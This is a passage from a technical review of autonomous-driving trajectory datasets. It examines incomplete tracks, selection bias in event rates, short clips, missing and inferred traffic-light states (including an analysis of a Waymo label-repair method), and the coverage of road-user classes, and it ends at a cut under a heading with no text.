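Many tracks are incomplete. Wilson and colleagues report an average track length of 5.16 seconds for the 11-second clips of Argoverse 2 and 2.48 seconds for the 5-second clips of Argoverse 1, about half a clip in each case. The average is 7.04 seconds for Waymo's 20-second segments and 19.8 seconds for the drone-based INTERACTION dataset. Some tracks are short because objects are hidden from the sensors, and others because cars drive out of range or the tracking software loses them.

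Waymo's dataset treats hidden road users differently, marking each moment when the sensors had no measurement and keeping road users who appear only in the part to be predicted. According to the Motion page, researchers can use these road users to study the prediction of unseen objects, though not for ordinary motion prediction. Waymo's benchmark does not test for them either. One of its measures, the overlap rate, counts how often a predicted path runs into another road user. Ettinger and colleagues leave out anyone who was not yet visible when the model made its prediction, so a path that goes straight through a cyclist hidden at that moment does not count as an overlap.

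Ivanovic and colleagues found that the Waymo tracks seem to stop 75 to 80 metres from the ego vehicle, perhaps because Waymo discards poor data on distant objects. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in the eight-second prediction period. If it reaches the intersection where the ego vehicle is waiting just as that period ends, it would have been beyond the cut-off when the period began, and the model would have no history for it.

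### Event rates in selected data

Once a team has selected clips for interest, the share of clips that contain an event no longer shows how common the event is on the road. Suppose that a fleet records 10,000 left turns across oncoming traffic and that 100 of them are near misses, a rate of 1 percent. The selection rules keep half of the near misses but only one in twenty of the ordinary turns, so a near miss is ten times as likely to survive:

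Near misses kept: 100 × 0.50 = 50

Ordinary turns kept: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Rate in the dataset: 50 / (50 + 495) = 9.2 percent

Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 turns, 100 of them near misses, and each near miss has a 50 percent chance of being kept in the dataset while each ordinary turn has a 5 percent chance. The dataset would then hold about 50 near misses and 495 ordinary turns, so the near-miss rate would look like 9 percent instead of 1 percent. An analyst can correct the rate by dividing each count by its chance of being kept, which gives 50 / 0.50 = 100 near misses and 495 / 0.05 = 9,900 ordinary turns. The ratio of the two chances is enough for this correction, since counting each near miss as a tenth of one also gives 5 / (5 + 495) = 1 percent. A rate per mile would require the actual chances and the total distance the fleet drove.

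A wrong ratio gives a wrong answer. Assuming that near misses were five times as likely to survive gives 2 percent, and assuming twenty times gives 0.5 percent.

None of the three teams published the ratio. Chang and colleagues come closest, reporting that they kept 320 of 1,006 hours of driving, or about 32 percent. But that is an average over everything the cars recorded, and the correction needs separate figures for near misses and ordinary turns. Argo AI saved the raw data for Argoverse 2 but did not release it, and the selection software is not public either. A random sample from the same logs, released alongside the selected clips, would let analysts estimate the ratio.

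Real selection rules are also more complicated than the example. Argoverse 2's scoring gives a near miss points for kinematics if someone brakes hard but not if nobody reacts, so some near misses are more likely to be selected than others. It also gives cyclists points for their category, which brings in more uneventful cyclist tracks. Selection would therefore tend to inflate the near-miss rate less for cyclists than for cars, which could make cyclists look safer relative to cars than they are.

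The same caution applies to Waymo's interactive validation set, where 77.5 percent of pairs are two vehicles, 14.9 percent are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6 percent are a vehicle and a cyclist. These shares depend on how often each kind of pair meets on the street, but also on how Ettinger and colleagues wrote their queries and how many matches of each kind they kept.

An analyst also cannot assume that every dramatic event is over-represented. The Waymo queries searched for high accelerations, but Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, found too few abrupt decelerations in the resulting data, possibly because Waymo's software smooths the tracks. Weighting also cannot restore events that had no chance of being kept. If every cyclist who emerged from behind a van has an incomplete track, none of them is a focal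 agent, so there are no examples to weight.

### Clips shorter than a signal cycle

The two-phase signal in the first section had a 70-second cycle. A 5-second Argoverse 1 clip covers 7 percent of that cycle, a 9-second Waymo window 13 percent, an 11-second Argoverse 2 clip 16 percent, and a full 20-second Waymo segment 29 percent. If the clips started at random moments, those would also be the chances of catching one particular light as it turned green. Real cycles can be longer, which would make these percentages smaller. The FLUID drone team recorded 204 cycles in about five hours, or one every 88 seconds.

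In that example, each approach has red for 36 seconds, so no clip in any of the three datasets can show a driver who arrives as the light turns red, waits and leaves on green. Even the 30-second logs that Wilson and colleagues started from would be too short. The same limit applies to any question about the effects of a long wait, such as whether pedestrians are more likely to cross on red after waiting half a minute, or whether drivers accept smaller gaps after missing several. The clips can show the crossing or the turn, but not the whole wait before it.

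A clip also cannot show what happens from one signal cycle to the next, such as a queue that fails to clear on the first green. Zhang and colleagues advise caution with the Waymo data partly because its short segments leave out how drivers adapt over several cycles. Joining clips is also difficult. Waymo gives every scene its own coordinate system with an arbitrary starting point. Researchers can use the Argoverse 2 software to find clips recorded at the same intersection, but the dataset has no signal states, as Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia (2025) point out in *CAMNet*.

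Zhang and colleagues counted cars in the Waymo data that set off from a standstill at an intersection, grouped by their position in the queue. They found 1,031 cars in second place but only 23 in sixth. An earlier study by Lin and Thomas, based on traffic-camera video of three US intersections, counted 470 in second place and 393 in sixth. Cars in a moving queue cross the line roughly two seconds apart, so the sixth car needs more than ten seconds of green, and a 20-second segment will often end before it gets there. Short queues, limited sensor range and the team's filters probably account for part of the drop.

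Short events fit better, but whether they fit still depends on how the makers divided the clip. In the same invented left turn, the prediction is made at 10 seconds. The car crossed its stop line at 7 seconds and would reach the cyclist's path at 13.6 seconds.

An Argoverse 1 clip would run from 8 to 13 seconds, beginning after the car had entered the intersection and ending before it reached the cyclist's path. Chang and colleagues considered five seconds enough to cross an intersection, which is reasonable for a car that doesn't have to wait. A Waymo window would run from 9 to 18 seconds, so it would include the whole encounter but only the last second of the wait. Only the Argoverse 2 clip, from 5 to 16 seconds, would contain both the car entering the intersection and the encounter.

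### The same Waymo segments since 2021

Waymo (2021) released the motion dataset in March of that year. Zhang and colleagues found that every version since then has contained the same 103,354 segments. Later versions add information about the same moments. Version 1.2.0 added driveway entrances and laser data for the first second of each window, and version 1.2.1 added processed camera data. The latest listed update, version 1.3.1 from October 2025, added the routes the ego vehicle could have taken. In August 2026, Waymo's site still listed 103,354 segments and 574 hours.

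In March 2025 Waymo released newer recordings in a separate End-to-End Driving Dataset, which has 5,000 segments of 20 seconds. The dataset consists of camera images, route instructions and the ego vehicle's path. Waymo lists no tracks for other road users in it, so it cannot replace the motion dataset for studying how people behave at intersections.

Argo AI's cars collected the Argoverse 2 data at about the same time, in 2020 and 2021, and Zhang and colleagues note that Argoverse is no longer being updated. The age of the recordings matters most to researchers studying automated vehicles, because the Waymo segments show software from before 2021, which Waymo has since changed considerably. To see how newer driverless taxis behave, Zhang and colleagues filmed them from a helicopter over Phoenix in January 2023.

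## Traffic light states that are missing, unknown or wrong

A clip shorter than a signal cycle can still show a light's colour for a few seconds if the team recorded the lights, but several teams did not. The others used methods ranging from a person with a camera on the pavement to a log from the signal system, and some inferred the colours afterwards from how the traffic moved. The method determines what researchers can use the colours to study.

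### Which datasets have signal states

inD covers only intersections without traffic lights. INTERACTION has one signalised intersection but does not include its signal states, so researchers cannot tell whether the vehicles that stopped there were required to.

Argoverse 2 has no signal states. Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting*, which documents the file format, lists identifiers, timestamps and a city for each clip, a type and a scoring category for each track, and a position, heading and velocity for each moment. In the map format described in Argoverse's *HD Maps*, a lane segment has a flag that shows whether it lies inside an intersection, but no field for traffic control, so the files do not directly separate signalised intersections from the rest. Argoverse 1 also lacks signal states, according to the comparison of large driving datasets in *Towards learning-based planning* by Karnchanachari,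 Geromichalos and colleagues (2024).

The same comparison lists two fleet datasets, Waymo's and Lyft Level 5 (1,118 hours), whose signal states come from vision software running in the car. Karnchanachari and colleagues' own dataset, nuPlan, which has 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, instead infers signal states from the traffic. Their software labels a light green if road users are moving through the intersection in the direction it controls, and red if they are slowing down or standing in the lane that leads up to it. This method covers every lane with observed traffic, including those whose lights the car's cameras could not see, but it has no evidence to use when a lane is empty.

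Drone teams film the lights from the ground, so they have to match the drone's clock with the ground cameras' clock. For SIND, Xu and colleagues aligned the videos using a synchronisation frame in each. For FLUID, Chen, Wu and colleagues set the drone and the ground cameras by a mobile phone clock accurate only to the second, then labelled the lights by hand once a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second. If a car crossed the stop line within a second of a colour change, the FLUID record cannot reliably show which colour the driver faced.

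Roadside installations can read the signals more directly. Schicktanz and colleagues published 2,585,610 states from the signal system's log at the DLR intersection. A full day would hold 2,592,000 (30 lights × 86,400 seconds), so 0.25 percent are missing, equivalent to 213 seconds for all 30 lights. INT2 also has signal states, and Yan, Li and colleagues show a signal cabinet in their diagram of the recording equipment, which suggests that the states come from the controller. The Waymo files link lights to lanes, as Monninger, Weber and Staab note in their comparison in *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment*. INT2 has such links too, though Yan, Li and colleagues present them as an advantage over the Waymo data.

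The traffic light data in two smaller drone datasets is harder to assess. CitySim covers both signalised and unsignalised intersections. Schicktanz and colleagues list it as having traffic light data, but the same table wrongly credits inD with such data. The University of Waterloo published one hour of drone data from a busy Canadian intersection, with a green, yellow or red state for ten movements, leaving out two of the four right turns. The dataset's documentation does not explain how the team obtained the states. Because each movement has its own state, an analyst can look up the light for oncoming traffic to check whether a green left turn was protected.

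| Dataset | Signal states | How the team obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | None | – |
| inD | Not applicable | – |
| Argoverse 1 and 2 | None | – |
| Waymo Open Motion | Partial | On-board cameras |
| Lyft Level 5 | Lights in the car's view | On-board cameras |
| nuPlan | Lanes with observed traffic | Inferred from the traffic |
| SIND | 8 lights | Ground camera, aligned with the drone video by hand |
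| FLUID | All three sites | Ground cameras, labelled by hand once a second |
| INT2 | All 16 sites, linked to lanes | Probably the signal controller |
| DLR Urban Traffic | 30 lights | Signal system, once a second |
| CitySim | Probably present | Unclear |
| Waterloo | 10 movements | Not documented |

### Why a car mostly sees the lights that face it

Traffic lights face the drivers they control, and hoods and housings hide the colour from the side. A car approaching an intersection sees the backs of the lights for oncoming traffic and, at best, the edges of those for the cross street. *Agent-aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) models how an automated car can work out the colour of a light it cannot see. The model assumes that each driver can observe only the light for their own direction of travel, and it treats other drivers' behaviour as evidence about the lights those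 drivers face.

The colour of one light only partly determines the colours of the others. If the northbound light is green, the cross street should have red. If the northbound light is red, the cross street may have green, yellow or red, and one of several left-turn phases may be running. Even the oncoming light can differ from the car's own, which causes the yellow trap described in the first section.

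Suppose the turning car in the invented left turn is the ego vehicle. Its cameras record a circular green for the northbound approach, but not the oncoming driver's light or the cyclist's, and both are needed to judge whether the turn was lawful.

Each approach to a four-armed intersection has three of the twelve vehicle movements, so a car that records only the traffic lights for its own approach misses 75 percent of the signal states.

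### The audit of Waymo's signal states

Yan, Liang and colleagues examined the signal states in the Waymo training and validation clips, but not the test clips. In the more than 360,000 clips that involve signalised intersections, 71.7 percent of the signal states are missing or unknown, close to the 75 percent expected if only one approach were visible. They counted one state per lane every tenth of a second, so a light that controls three lanes counts three times at each step.

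A traffic light's state is unknown when the file records a signal at that place without a colour, and missing when the file has no entry for the signal. It is wrong when the colour contradicts the traffic. In one clip, a left-turn light is red while several vehicles set off from a standstill and cross the stop line. In another, only three of eight movements have a colour, and two of those three are on the same approach.

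No independent record of these lights exists, so Yan, Liang and colleagues looked for wrong states indirectly, by counting clips in which at least one vehicle crossed the stop line while its light was labeled red. They found this in 15.7 percent of the nine-second clips. Running a red light is rare, so a rate this high points mainly to wrong labels. The rate was lower at intersections with low speed limits, perhaps because the recording car spends longer there and its cameras see the lights better.

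The percentage is not a rate per driver, because a busy intersection gives more drivers a chance to trigger the count and one car can trigger it in several overlapping clips. As worded, the definition would also include a lawful right turn on red.

After the repair, the share fell to 2.9 percent. The earlier figure includes only vehicles whose light had a colour in the original file, while the later one covers every light at the intersection. The violation count fell by four fifths even though the repaired data had more than three times as many states that a vehicle could violate.

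### How the repair works

The Waymo map does not mark intersections, so the software finds them by looking for lanes that split or merge, and groups these lanes. It treats a group as signalised if at least one of its lanes has a signal record. The software therefore does not repair intersections whose lights the ego vehicle never recorded. It processes the others in six steps.

1. It estimates the colour of each light from the traffic. For every movement and every tenth of a second, it averages the acceleration and speed of the vehicles over the second before and the second after. It leaves out right-turning vehicles, since many may go on red. An average acceleration above 0.5 m/s² points to green, and one below −2 m/s² to red. In between, speed decides: above 3.5 m/s (about 13 km/h) points to green and below 0.5 m/s to red. Anything else gives no estimate.

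2. It assigns the estimate a confidence. Each vehicle contributes up to 1, depending on its distance from the stop line and its speed or acceleration, and the software adds up the contributions. A car driving at a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h) counts fully from 30 metres before the line until 8 metres after it. Its contribution fades to nothing at 60 metres.

3. It decides whether to keep the original label. If there is none, it uses the estimate, however weak. If the two agree, it keeps the label and gives it a weight of 100. If they disagree, it overwrites the label when the confidence is at least 1, and otherwise keeps the label with a weight of 0. If there is no estimate, the label stays with a weight of 0.1. An estimated colour gets its confidence as its weight.

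4. It chooses a permitted combination of greens. US signals generally follow a standard scheme, the ring-and-barrier diagram, which shows which movements may have green together. A four-armed intersection has ten such combinations. The software picks the one that matches the labels with the greatest total weight. If several tie, it takes the one that contradicts the least weight, and if they still tie, it keeps the combination from the moment before.

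5. It removes any green or red that lasts three seconds or less between two stretches of the other colour, and extends the earlier state to cover the gap.

6. It turns the last two seconds of every green into yellow.

Waymo's format distinguishes arrows from circular lights, but the software assigns a green arrow only if one already appeared for that movement in the original clip. A protected left turn therefore gets a circular green if the car never recorded its light. The software never produces flashing lights, and it gives a bicycle lane the state of the nearest vehicle lane, although cyclists sometimes have their own signals.

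### How accurate the repair is

To test the method against known light colours, Yan, Liang and colleagues simulated a real intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using the traffic simulator SUMO. They ran three signal plans for an hour each, two with fixed timing and one that responds to traffic. They cut the data into nine-second clips and degraded the labels to resemble Waymo's. In each clip, they kept the light states for a randomly chosen car's own direction, removed 80 percent of the states for other directions, and made 5 percent of the remaining ones wrong. The method recovered 97.0 and 97.7 percent of the states under the fixed plans and 96.1 percent under the responsive one.

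These figures probably overstate the accuracy somewhat, because the researchers tried 960 combinations of thresholds on the same simulated hours used for the test and kept the best one. The task is also easier than the percentages suggest, because a program that always answered "red" would be right more than half the time. No permitted signal combination gives green to more than half of the eight movements, and most give it to only two. The simulated signals had a three-second yellow, whereas the repair gives the Waymo lights a fixed two-second yellow.

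SUMO's drivers stop at red by default, so a simulation with these drivers cannot show what the repair does when a driver runs a red light.

Yan, Liang and colleagues also expect the method to do worse at intersections with five or more arms, unusual shapes or complicated lanes. The software may group lanes wrongly at large intersections and at those where the right-turn lane runs far from the other lanes. The researchers did not repair the test clips, which contain only one second of movement. A model trained on repaired labels and submitted to Waymo's benchmark will therefore be tested on unrepaired ones.

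### A lone driver who runs a red light

The following account of what happens to a real violation in this process is derived from the published thresholds and is not a finding of Yan, Liang and colleagues.

Suppose a northbound driver crosses the stop line at a steady 15 m/s when the light has been red for some time. The camera reads the light correctly, so the original label is red. Nobody else is near the intersection.

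Average acceleration: 0 m/s², between −2 and 0.5, so speed decides.

Average speed: 15 m/s, above 3.5, so the estimate is green.

Confidence: 1.0, which just reaches the threshold of 1.0.

The software overwrites the correct red with green. The driver comes within 30 metres of the line two seconds before crossing it and is 8 metres past it about half a second afterwards. The averaging adds a second at each end, so the green lasts from 3 seconds before the crossing to 1.5 seconds after it. These 4.5 seconds of green are too long for the fifth step to remove. The sixth step turns the last two seconds into yellow, starting half a second before the car reaches the line. The repaired file therefore shows the driver entering on yellow instead of red.

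Correct labels for the other seven movements do not prevent this. If no vehicles are there to confirm them, each label has a weight of 0.1, and their total of 0.7 is less than the driver's weight of 1.0.

The estimate would still be green if one car were waiting at the line in the next lane, because the average speed would be (15 + 0) / 2 = 7.5 m/s. Four waiting cars, all counted fully, would bring the average down to 15 / 5 = 3 m/s. That is too slow for green and too fast for red, so there would be no estimate and the original red would stay.

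Cross traffic can save the red, but only if it is moving. This table assumes that no other vehicles are waiting on the driver's own road:

| Cross street | Weight for the driver's green | Weight for a cross-street green | Driver's light after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, labels correct | At least 1.0 | At most 0.7 | Green, then yellow |
| Two cars waiting, labels missing | 3 | 0 | Green, then yellow |
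| One car driving through, label missing | 1 | 1 | Same as the moment before |
| Two cars driving through, labels missing | 1 | 2 | Red |
| One car driving through, label green | 1 | 100 | Red |

The second row matters most. Yan, Liang and colleagues note that drivers run a red light more often just after it has changed than well into the red. Cross traffic is usually still stopped then, and the software counts the stopped cars as further evidence that the driver had a green light.

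The last two rows show that the ego vehicle's position also matters. If it is on the cross street, its cameras have probably recorded the green there, so one moving car is enough to preserve the violation. If it is waiting at the red that the driver runs, the cross-street label is probably missing, and two moving cars are needed to preserve the violation.

Traffic waiting on the driver's own road can also help preserve the driver's red. In every permitted combination, a green for traffic going straight comes with a green for either the left turn beside it or the oncoming traffic. If the file has a confirmed red for both, a green for the driver would not match any permitted combination.

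### What inferred labels can and cannot test

Using inferred labels to study how road users respond to lights is circular, because the software derived the colour from that response. The same problem affects the fall in red-light running from 15.7 to 2.9 percent, because Yan, Liang and colleagues designed the method so that most vehicles do not run a red light, then measured its success by how few do. The fall shows that the new labels fit the paths much better, but not how many of the remaining violations are real or how many real ones the repair removed.

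The start of a green is just as unreliable. If a single car waits at a light with no original label and then sets off at 2 m/s², its average acceleration over the two-second window passes 0.5 m/s² about half a second before it moves. The repaired light therefore turns green about half a second before the car starts, whether the driver reacted to the real green at once or after five seconds. These labels cannot be used to measure how quickly drivers react to a green light. They also cannot be used to study how drivers decide whether to stop on yellow, since every yellow is two seconds long and its timing depends on when the traffic stopped.

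Inferred labels also leak future information into a prediction test. The label at the moment of prediction is based partly on the next second of traffic, which is part of what the model has to predict. In the example above, the new label would reveal that the car was about to leave.

The repaired labels are still useful when the light's colour is only context for what is being studied. A simulator needs some plausible state for lights the ego vehicle could not see, and a repaired label is better than an empty one or a red light that a whole queue drives through. The labels are also good enough for sorting clips by phase, for example to find left turns during which oncoming traffic was moving. A researcher studying violations can use them to narrow the search, starting with clips where the original label and the estimate disagree, but needs evidence other than vehicle movement to settle each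 case.

Inference from traffic works better for things that do not change, such as which light controls which lane. Monninger and colleagues inferred this from the Lyft data. One of their methods starts by assuming that every light controls every lane, and drops a pairing only if clearly more than 5 percent of the vehicles in that lane drove through while that light was red. Lyft's cars covered the same 10 kilometres of road repeatedly, so each lane has many passes and one driver running a red light cannot change the result. A light's colour at a particular moment must be inferred from the few vehicles there at the time.

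To study compliance, researchers must have signal colours from a source that does not depend on the traffic. SIND provides these, because its ground camera recorded only the lights. Xu and colleagues combined the colours with the drone's tracks and found 29 cars running the red in seven hours. Researchers could also use such datasets to measure how many violations the Waymo repair erases, for example by hiding most of SIND's signal states, running the repair on the paths and counting the known violations that remain.

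### How much signal input improves predictions

Researchers usually measure the value of an input with an ablation, in which they remove it from a model and see how much the error grows. For traffic lights, the increase ranges from almost nothing to more than a hundredfold, mostly because the experiments remove different things.

*Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019) reports the largest effect. Its model was given the future states of the light as well as the present one. Over five seconds, position errors were roughly 1.5 to 30 times smaller than without that information. Over 15 seconds, in a scenario where the light went from green through yellow to red, they were 9 to 150 times smaller. This is plausible because a driver's next 15 seconds depend heavily on whether the light is about to change. But a car has the light's future states only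 if the signal system transmits its timing, and short clips recorded by a fleet seldom include that timing.

At the other extreme, *Interaction-Based Trajectory Prediction Over a Hybrid Traffic Graph* (2020) reports only a slight improvement from training the model to predict the state of the light as well as the paths. That experiment measured whether learning about lights helps the model, not whether a reliable signal record would help.

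In *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025), adding traffic light information improved accuracy by 2.61 to 7.44 percent, with the largest gains at the end of the predicted path. The model also received each vehicle's position relative to the light, which helps it predict where a car will stop. The model in *V2X-RECT* (2025) uses the light to decide which road users can affect one another and ignores pairs that the signal keeps apart. According to the paper, this filtering makes the predictions more accurate.

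*Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports that removing the model's traffic signal module reduced accuracy about as much as removing its attention over space and time. The module is described as both a traffic sign module and a traffic light module, so the result is weak evidence about lights alone.

Removing a model's traffic light module also makes the model smaller, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the module and feeding it a constant or shuffled light colour.

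A small average improvement can also include a large improvement in the cases where the light matters most. A model can often predict what a car will do without the light, because a car that has been braking for a second has already shown that it will stop. The light helps most when recent movement is uninformative, as with a car that is standing at the line or approaching at a steady speed just as the colour changes. Suppose the signal halves the error in one prediction out of ten and makes no difference in the rest. If the errors are otherwise equal, the average falls by only 5 percent, which is within the range of the 2025 result. Reporting errors separately for clips in which a light changes would show whether the improvement is concentrated there.

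Repaired labels would probably make the signal look more useful than it is, because they include information from one second into the future. Yan, Liang and colleagues did not train a prediction model on the repaired labels. A fair experiment would train one model on the original Waymo labels and another on the repaired ones, then test both at intersections with an independent signal record, such as SIND's or DLR's.

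## Road users who are absent, rare or merged into one class

A driver who stops halfway through a turn on a green light has often stopped for a person on the crossing. Researchers cannot explain the stop from signal data unless the dataset also includes that person and labels them as walking or riding. Datasets differ widely in how many pedestrians and riders they include and how finely they classify them.

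### How finely each dataset sorts road users

| Dataset | Classes of moving road user | Vulnerable road users, share of tracks | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | Cars; pedestrians and cyclists together | About 5% | Xu and colleagues |
| inD | Cars, trucks, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | About 40% | Xu and colleagues |
| SIND | Cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles, bicycles, tricycles, pedestrians | 62.6% | Xu and colleagues |
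| HetroD | Vehicles, two-wheelers, pedestrians (the groups in its benchmark) | 69.9% | Chen, Chang and colleagues |
| Waymo Open Motion | Vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | 11.5% | Chen, Chang and colleagues |
| Argoverse 2 | Vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians | 10.0% | Chen, Chang and colleagues |

A researcher can split INTERACTION's joint pedestrian and cyclist class by speed, since few people on foot reach 5 metres a second. But this fails for a cyclist waiting at the kerb. The difference matters most then, because three seconds later the cyclist may be in the middle of the road, while a pedestrian would still be near the edge.

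Bock and colleagues describe five classes of road user in inD, while Xu and colleagues count four, with trucks and buses in one class. Neither list has a class for motorcyclists, so any who rode through Aachen during filming are either under another class or missing from the data. The inD files also give no size for pedestrians and cyclists.

A benchmark may score only some of the classes in its dataset. According to Wilson and colleagues, the benchmarks for INTERACTION, Argoverse 1 and nuScenes (a fleet dataset from Boston and Singapore) each scored one class. Waymo's scored three, and Argoverse 2's scores five.

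### What the shares measure

Published figures for the share of vulnerable road users in inD range from 39.4 to 43 percent. Connected Automated Driving's release notice, *Drone dataset of naturalistic road user trajectories from intersections* (2020), lists more than 8,400 vehicles, 2,400 bicycles and 3,300 pedestrians, which puts the share at about 40 percent. These counts add up to at least 14,100, some 500 more than the 13,599 tracks given in later papers, so the two totals cannot describe the same set of tracks. The 43 percent in the SinD 2.0 paper by Li and colleagues probably comes from a pre-release estimate by Bock and colleagues of more than 5,000 vulnerable road users among 11,500.

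SIND's 62.6 percent comes from a single intersection in Tianjin. In SinD 2.0, which covers six sites, the share is 34.8 percent. SOTIF-AVLab, which distributes the files, describes the traffic at the Xi'an site as mainly vehicles.

A class's share of tracks is also a poor measure of how much movement the researchers recorded, because a pedestrian who crosses one road counts as much as a car that drives through the whole scene. In SinD 2.0, vulnerable road users make up 34.8 percent of the tracks but only 9.6 percent of the distance travelled (404 of 4,188 kilometres). At the Changchun site they account for about 1 percent of the distance (8 of 837 kilometres).

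Parked cars distort the comparison between drone and fleet data. Vulnerable road users make up 11.5 percent of all road users in the Waymo data, but Ivanovic and colleagues found that 53.6 percent of Waymo road users were stationary. If all of these were vehicles, vulnerable road users would make up about a quarter of those that move. Not all fleet datasets have low shares. Chen, Chang and colleagues give 46.3 percent for nuPlan, four times the Waymo figure.

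### The dispute over INTERACTION's missing pedestrians

Xu and colleagues questioned whether INTERACTION is complete. They wrote that the published image of its one signalised intersection suggests many pedestrians use it, but the files for that site contain no pedestrians or cyclists.

The INTERACTION paper does not settle the matter. Zhan and colleagues state that the dataset includes everyone who may influence how the drivers behave, and they criticise datasets recorded from cars for failing to guarantee this. They also describe software that detects vehicles and pedestrians in traffic-camera video, the kind they used at this site. But their summary table gives vehicle counts for each location, 3,775 for this one, and no pedestrian counts.

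The SIND paper's charge appears to be wrong about bicycles. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and bicycles at the same site. All six of its authors had also worked on the SIND paper, so they are in effect correcting their own claim, although they do not present it that way. The 2023 paper does not list pedestrians at that site, but it does list them at INTERACTION's unsignalised intersections in the United States. The INTERACTION team does not appear to have published a reply.

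The signalised site probably has some bicycle tracks and no pedestrian tracks. Anyone with access to the files could check this in a few minutes, and should do so before using the site to study turning vehicles. The site also has no signal states, so the files would not show whether a car stopped for a red light or for a pedestrian. A model trained on these stops would have no data on what caused them.

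### Who runs the red light in SIND

SIND's signal record allowed Xu and colleagues to count the vehicles that crossed on red or yellow, by class:

| Class | Entered on red | Entered on yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 29 | 122 |
| Truck | 3 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle | 1,072 | 86 |
| Bicycle | 698 | 69 |
| Tricycle | 108 | 14 |

The team checked the light as motor vehicles crossed the stop line. For motorcycles, bicycles and tricycles, it used the edge of the pedestrian crossing instead, because their riders may wait beyond the stop line.

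In seven hours of video, a car ran the red about once every 14 minutes, and a two- or three-wheeler about once every 13 seconds. Turning the counts into rates requires the number of road users in each class, which the paper's text does not give. It does give the totals for two groups. Of the 13,248 tracks, 62.6 percent are vulnerable road users, so about 8,293 belong to them and 4,955 to cars, trucks and buses:

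Motor vehicles on red: 32 / 4,955 = 0.6 percent

Two- and three-wheelers on red: 1,878 / 8,293 = 22.6 percent

Both rates are too low, because both denominators include road users who could not have been counted as violators. The first includes right-turning vehicles, which Chinese rules allow to turn on red. The second includes every pedestrian, although Xu and colleagues did not label pedestrian violations. The true rate for riders must therefore be well above 22.6 percent.

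Li and colleagues report a red-light running rate of 41.71 percent for non-motorised vehicles at the Tianjin site in SinD 2.0. If the rate was the same in the original recordings, they would contain about 4,500 two- and three-wheelers and 3,800 pedestrians, which is plausible.

Some of the newer rates look less reliable. Li and colleagues report that 18.06 percent of motor vehicles ran red lights at one Chongqing site and 14.04 percent at another, many times the rate for motor vehicles in SIND. Drivers in Chongqing may behave differently, but the labeling rule, as Li and colleagues describe it, has no exception for right turns. They also warn that the labels inherit errors in the map, the tracks and the software that matches vehicles to lights, and they have yet to publish a large manual check. Until they do, these rates are more useful for finding clips to watch than for comparing cities.

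The SIND counts also suggest that drivers and riders break the rule in different ways. Cars entered on yellow four times as often as on red, as expected if drivers misjudge the end of a green. Motorcycles entered on red twelve times as often as on yellow, which suggests that many riders crossed well into the red phase. A prediction model trained mostly on cars would learn that a red light reliably stops traffic, which was far from true for riders at this intersection.

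SinD 2.0 adds one pedestrian label, for those who walk mostly outside the crossing. Pedestrians walked 57.7 percent of their total distance outside the crossings in Tianjin and 8.94 percent in Changchun. The dataset has no label for pedestrians who cross on red. SOTIF-AVLab notes that pedestrians and vehicles in Tianjin share a signal, so a researcher could identify these violations from the signal record and the tracks.

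### Manoeuvres that a class name does not cover

A dataset with a motorcycle class can still contain few of the maneuvers that motorcyclists make. Chen, Chang and colleagues recorded HetroD in Taiwan partly to capture hook turns and lane splitting (riding between two lanes of cars). They argue that most public datasets mainly contain traffic that keeps to its lanes.

Lane splitting is hard to predict for models that rely on the HD map because the rider does not follow a lane. In a hook turn, the rider goes straight to the far corner, then waits there for the side street's green light. If a model's input covers only the first stage, the track looks like a scooter going straight. Predicting the second stage requires the state of the side street's light, and the wait may last longer than an entire Argoverse 2 clip. HetroD's flights last about 20 minutes, so they can contain the whole turn, including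 the wait.

Pedestrians also do not always use crossings as a map would suggest. At the Xi'an site, which has no central refuge island, Li and colleagues analysed 1,447 tracks of vulnerable road users. Of these, 1,362 entered the central area of the intersection, and 266 spent at least three seconds there moving slowly or standing still. A model built on the assumption that people stay on the crossing or pavement would do badly with those 266.

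How rare a class is depends on where the data was recorded. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit, two of the six cities in Argoverse 2.

### People and signals of intent that the files rarely label

No class list in the table above has an entry for wheelchair users, children or e-scooter riders. They may well be in the recordings under another class, but a researcher cannot select them to test how well a model predicts their movements.

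The Argoverse 2 Sensor Dataset, which contains camera images and laser scans, has categories for wheelchairs, strollers, dogs and wheeled devices such as e-scooters. It has 1,000 scenes of 15 seconds each, or about four hours in total. The 763 hours of motion-forecasting clips in the same release have only five categories of moving road user.

Detection software could in principle add the missing classes to longer recordings, but Wilson and colleagues found that their detector performed poorly on wheelchairs, strollers and e-scooters. Detectors have improved since. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average precision over all 26 scored categories was 0.18 for their detector and 0.46 for the best entry they list from December 2022. That average does not show how well the better detector finds wheelchairs.

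Researchers could also infer some classes from the size of the box around a person. The Waymo files give each road user's height, but a short pedestrian may be a child or an adult in a wheelchair. The two move differently, and a child is more likely to run into the road.

The Argoverse 2 and SIND files have no fields for turn indicators, raised arms or the direction in which a pedestrian is looking, all of which can signal what a road user intends to do.

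When a car waits at a stop line with its indicator on, in a lane from which drivers may turn left or go straight, the driver opposite knows that it will turn. A prediction model that receives only the car's track has no evidence either way until the car starts to turn. If the model divides its predictions evenly between the two movements, it loses points because it lacked information that the driver opposite had.

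Turn indicators would be difficult to recover from drone video because, at 4 centimetres a pixel, a lamp 15 centimetres wide is only about four pixels across, and it is often in bright sunlight. The FLUID team published its videos, so other researchers can try. Cameras on a vehicle or a pole are close enough to see a nearby indicator or a cyclist's outstretched arm, but dataset teams would have to label these signals and include the labels with the tracks.

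### How an average hides a rare class

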